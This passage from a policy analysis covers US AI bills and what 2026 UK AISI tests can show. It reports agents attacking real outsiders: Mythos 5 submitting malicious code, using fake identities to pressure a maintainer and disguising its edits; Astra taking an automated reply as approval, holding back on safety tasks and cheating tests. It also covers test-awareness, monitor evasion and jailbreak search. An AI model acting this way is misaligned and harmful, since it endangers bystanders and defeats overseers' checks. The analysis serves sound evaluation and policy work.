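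Timing makes this worse because the override has no delayed start, whereas large developers would get at least a year to publish a federal framework and commission their first audit. Verifiers would come later still, since the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and top-tier developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, in which Congress would override working state laws before the federal replacement could function. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

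The override covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but not a ban on releasing a model that its developer should know is unreasonably dangerous. On a literal reading, California could not enforce much of the disclosure law that Governor Newsom signed, but could still pass the ban he vetoed. A court might decide that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, so a state that passed one would face a long lawsuit.

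### The Senate draft that would let Washington block a model

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have negotiated a bill that could go further than any of these. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so these terms come from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters.

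The duty resembles the "reasonable care" in the bill that Newsom vetoed, but adds a useful power. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the secretary has to produce evidence that a model is dangerous. If the developer had to produce evidence of its precautions instead, it would lose by staying silent, and the government would need fewer experts to begin a case, though it would still need experts to recognise a poor answer.

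The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. This requirement matters because a power to block models is of little use if the only evidence comes from the developer. In early September, Gold (2026) still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

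Their report came out on the day that the heads of the AI companies signed the White House accord and Cruz blocked Warner's bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House event and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This suggests that Democrats had not settled on a single approach either.

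Hawley's bill has been with the Commerce Committee since September 2025, and Warner's July bill went to the same committee. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's proposals were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act appears not to have had a floor vote. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

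## What the tests can show: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 findings

A law that makes a model's sale conditional on test results relies on the model behaving after release much as it did in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published two investigations in 2026 that show how uncertain this is. One began with a hacking test on the live internet, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The other tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated versions of the same situation.

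### The July test on the live internet

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3 percent).

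The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target is likely to install. Mythos 5 submitted such code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

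The design of the test explains some of this behaviour. UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents which uses were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But other agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A regulator who saw only the 21 percent figure would know none of this, which is a good reason to require the instructions and transcripts along with the score.

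The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual margin of error for a percentage, which assumes separate trials, therefore doesn't apply to the 43 runs.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another AI system made up the results of its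 actions, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model what it thought of the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

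A model like Mythos 5 could correctly answer every question about attacking strangers and then attack a stranger during a long task. This is a serious problem for any question-and-answer test, including China's launch assessment, which has a 90 percent pass mark.

It also makes logs harder to monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept false excuses like this. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

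### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September, a few weeks before it published the replays, UK AISI released *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a study that simulated the whole test. The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, has already failed many times and appears to have internet access by accident. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times, mostly with Claude Opus 5 simulating the outside world.

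The UK AI Security Institute counted a simulation as a full attack when the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exact percentages.

| Model and scenarios | Full attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, all scenarios | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all scenarios | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5, a smaller set | 0% |
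| GPT-6 Astra, the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks | 26 of 50 runs |
| The same ten, with a sentence ruling out anything not listed | 4 of 49 runs |

If all 500 or so of Astra's runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around 29.2 percent would be about 25 to 33 percent. But the five runs of each scenario tend to have similar results. If they always matched, there would in effect be only 100 trials, and the interval would widen to about 20 to 38 percent. In either case, the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance.

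Neither interval estimates how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. UK AISI designed the scenarios to resemble incidents in which models had already misbehaved, and few customers give a model a nearly impossible hacking task. But many runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, an instruction to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting that the reply was automated. Software that companies use to run agents could cause the same problem if it sends automatic replies, and a log that recorded such a reply as "user approved" would be wrong.

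In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. But if the law required a new model to be no worse than the last one, Astra would pass on OpenAI's measure and fail on UK AISI's. The EU's Code of Practice has an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer", so whether a model qualifies could depend on which tests the developer compares.

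### Safeguards off, and the product people use

UK AISI ran both studies without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw. The 29.2 percent figure therefore describes Astra's inclinations in these scenarios, and the rate for the released product is probably much lower.

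The difference is smaller for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model comes without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart, so customers can't rely on those classifiers to stop an attack like the one in July. UK AISI says that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, so they may differ from the version customers use in other ways.

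A regulator needs results both with and without safeguards. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and a filter stops 95 percent of those attacks. An attack would then get through in about 1.5 percent of runs. If a later version attempted attacks twice as often, that figure would double, even if the filter still stopped 95 percent of them. Testing only the finished product would show the increase but not its cause. Results without safeguards also matter because developers' staff may use a model before its filters are ready, and anyone who stole the weights could run it without them.

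### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for statements that its surroundings are artificial or that it is being graded. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, and counts only what the model writes down. It treats "oversight gaming" as a special case, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result.

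These counts can miss many cases where a model suspects a test. They leave out any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and they can miss written ones too. UK AISI's tools overlooked some of Astra's written suspicions when processing whole transcripts, so the researchers began to assess each message separately.

Evaluation awareness seems to be getting more common. Souly and colleagues' manual analysis suggests that Astra considered whether its surroundings were simulated more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded Astra from their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results, and they found that awareness had also increased in recent Anthropic models. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its closed test environments had found enough clues to identify the institute by name, as well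 as one of its human operators.

A model can look safer than it is if it detects that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it identified them as a likely test of its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

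Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in four out of five test runs, the testers will measure an attack rate of 4 percent, while users face a rate of 20 percent. A more convincing simulation would raise the measured rate even though the model had not changed.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes argued that an attack was acceptable because its targets were simulated, so it might behave better with real people. UK AISI does not think this excuses the result. Astra attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence that it was in a simulation was false. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it miscounted 63 characters. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real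 damage, as Mythos 5 nearly did in July. Examiners should therefore take a simulated attack seriously even if the model said the targets weren't real, but should be more cautious about a clean result.

Tests of ability have a similar weakness. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low hacking score could therefore mean that the model didn't try.

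Cheating can push scores the other way. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI has people review transcripts before it publishes scores, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. A law that relied on a developer's scores would need to require a similar review.

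### How many clean trials are enough

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, a rare failure is hard to rule out. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

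For a small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6 in 100 |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if Astra had completed all 500 of its simulated runs without an attack, its true attack rate in those scenarios could have been as high as 0.6 percent. To show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, UK AISI would have needed about 30,000 runs without an attack, or about 47,000 runs if one had included an attack.

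A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high for a product that many people use. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. Over a million attempts, the expected number of failures is 100. That many failures might be tolerable if each is an insulting answer, but not if each provides usable instructions for a biological weapon.

Running 30,000 trials is affordable when each is a short question, but long agent tasks are much harder to repeat. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost $1.5 million and take about a week on 1,000 machines. Studying the transcripts could cost more. At the roughly $300 per transcript that METR spent on the Hugging Face attack,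 it would cost $9 million, nearly all of the $10 million that Congress set aside to establish CAISI.

In 2026 UK AISI released a tool that saves testers some effort by continuing to test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. But it doesn't reduce the number of clean trials needed to rule out a very rare failure.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble later use and that one trial has no effect on the next. Neither assumption holds for a determined attacker, who learns from each refusal and changes the next request.

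If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 of the requests that testers write, an attacker who finds one of the requests that work can reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate for these people is then close to 100 percent. UK AISI showed in February 2026 that this search can be automated. It described a technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards that work on many different requests, in even the best-defended systems.

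For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is the time and skill needed to find the first working attack. If expert red-teamers with good access fail for 500 hours, that suggests most amateurs would fail too. It is weaker evidence about a group with thousands of hours to spend or a new technique. A regulator could set a legal minimum for red-teaming effort, but would have to raise it as attackers' tools improved.

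An agent can also act like an adaptive attacker. Astra sometimes retried under a new identity after a maintainer turned it down, and sent harmless contributions first to gain trust. A test that stops after the first refusal would miss these attacks.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks can lose their value within months. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the top tier of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). California took longer than those 14 months to get from the first version of its AI safety bill to a law in force.

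Suppose a legislature had decided in July 2025 that any model scoring above 50 percent on Tier 4 needed an outside evaluation. The rule would still trigger an evaluation of Astra. But it could not support stricter duties for more capable models, because a score of 97.6 percent leaves only 2.4 points to distinguish them. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper models would also pass 50 percent, bringing more and more of the industry under the rule. When Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems, the legislature would also have had to amend the law or keep using a version with known errors.

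Hacking benchmarks are also becoming less informative. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new test and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent. Astra's score was therefore about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and 3.4 times Sol's on the new one. The new flaws may simply be harder, so these results don't prove that contamination inflated the old scores. Even so, a legal threshold of 50 percent would have covered both models on the old test and neither on the new one.

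Even a new test may be too easy. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had not planted a way in, and it had passed a security design review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent. That figure applies only to the test conditions. UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

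Harder tests still exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark that tests models on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and any of the hardest ones. A law could keep up with such changes if it named the dangerous ability and let an expert body choose the current test and threshold.

That body would also have to decide how much computing power a model may use during the test. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a low score could get one by limiting its model's computing power. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

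### Tests that do damage

A law that requires more hacking tests could also cause more accidents. UK AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July. The institute noticed only when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another outside tester reported similar incidents on 4 August, the day UK AISI disclosed its own.

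Companies may not know how much damage their tests have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Preparing material for an outside review by METR helped the company find those transcripts in August.

UK AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in its own evaluations. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That is the right standard for compulsory tests, especially since outside evaluators receive versions of a model with few safeguards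 under rules such as the EU's Code of Practice.

Safer tests may be less informative, however. An agent with no real internet access has more chances to notice that its surroundings are fake, which is one reason UK AISI found Astra's results hard to interpret. Testers can reduce this problem by improving their simulations. Souly and colleagues, for example, let the simulator go back and correct mistakes that the model spotted. For the most dangerous actions, a less realistic test is still better than a realistic one that harms people outside the test.

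### Why failures count for more than passes

Despite these problems, a failure is still informative. Mythos 5's attack on a real project proved that the model was capable of such behaviour, and establishing that did not require 30,000 trials. A regulator could reasonably require repairs after one serious failure, as long as the transcript showed that the testers had not caused it by mistake. A test with no failures supports a much narrower claim, such as a failure rate below 1 in 100 in the situations tested.

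Developers and customers can also learn from failures what to fix. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of bounds, full attacks fell from 52 percent of runs to 8 percent. Because there were only 49 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent, so the sentence is not a sufficient safeguard. But it is easy to add, and an examiner could check whether a company's standard instructions include it. During OpenAI's new hacking benchmark, Astra also found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

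Varying the tests helps more than only repeating them. If UK AISI ran its 100 scenarios ten times as often, it would measure the rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios more precisely but learn nothing about a fault that appears only in other situations. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited number of scenarios and one kind of misbehaviour. If three teams with different methods each had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a fault, at least one would find it 78 percent of the time. Teams that share tools and assumptions would do worse, so a regulator has reason to choose evaluators who work differently from the developer and from one another.

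Testing can also continue after release. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. The paper still calls tests before deployment necessary, but recommends that control depend mainly on staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Under such a rule, a developer whose model passed its tests could offer it to a limited group for a limited time, and would need evidence from actual use to extend the permission.
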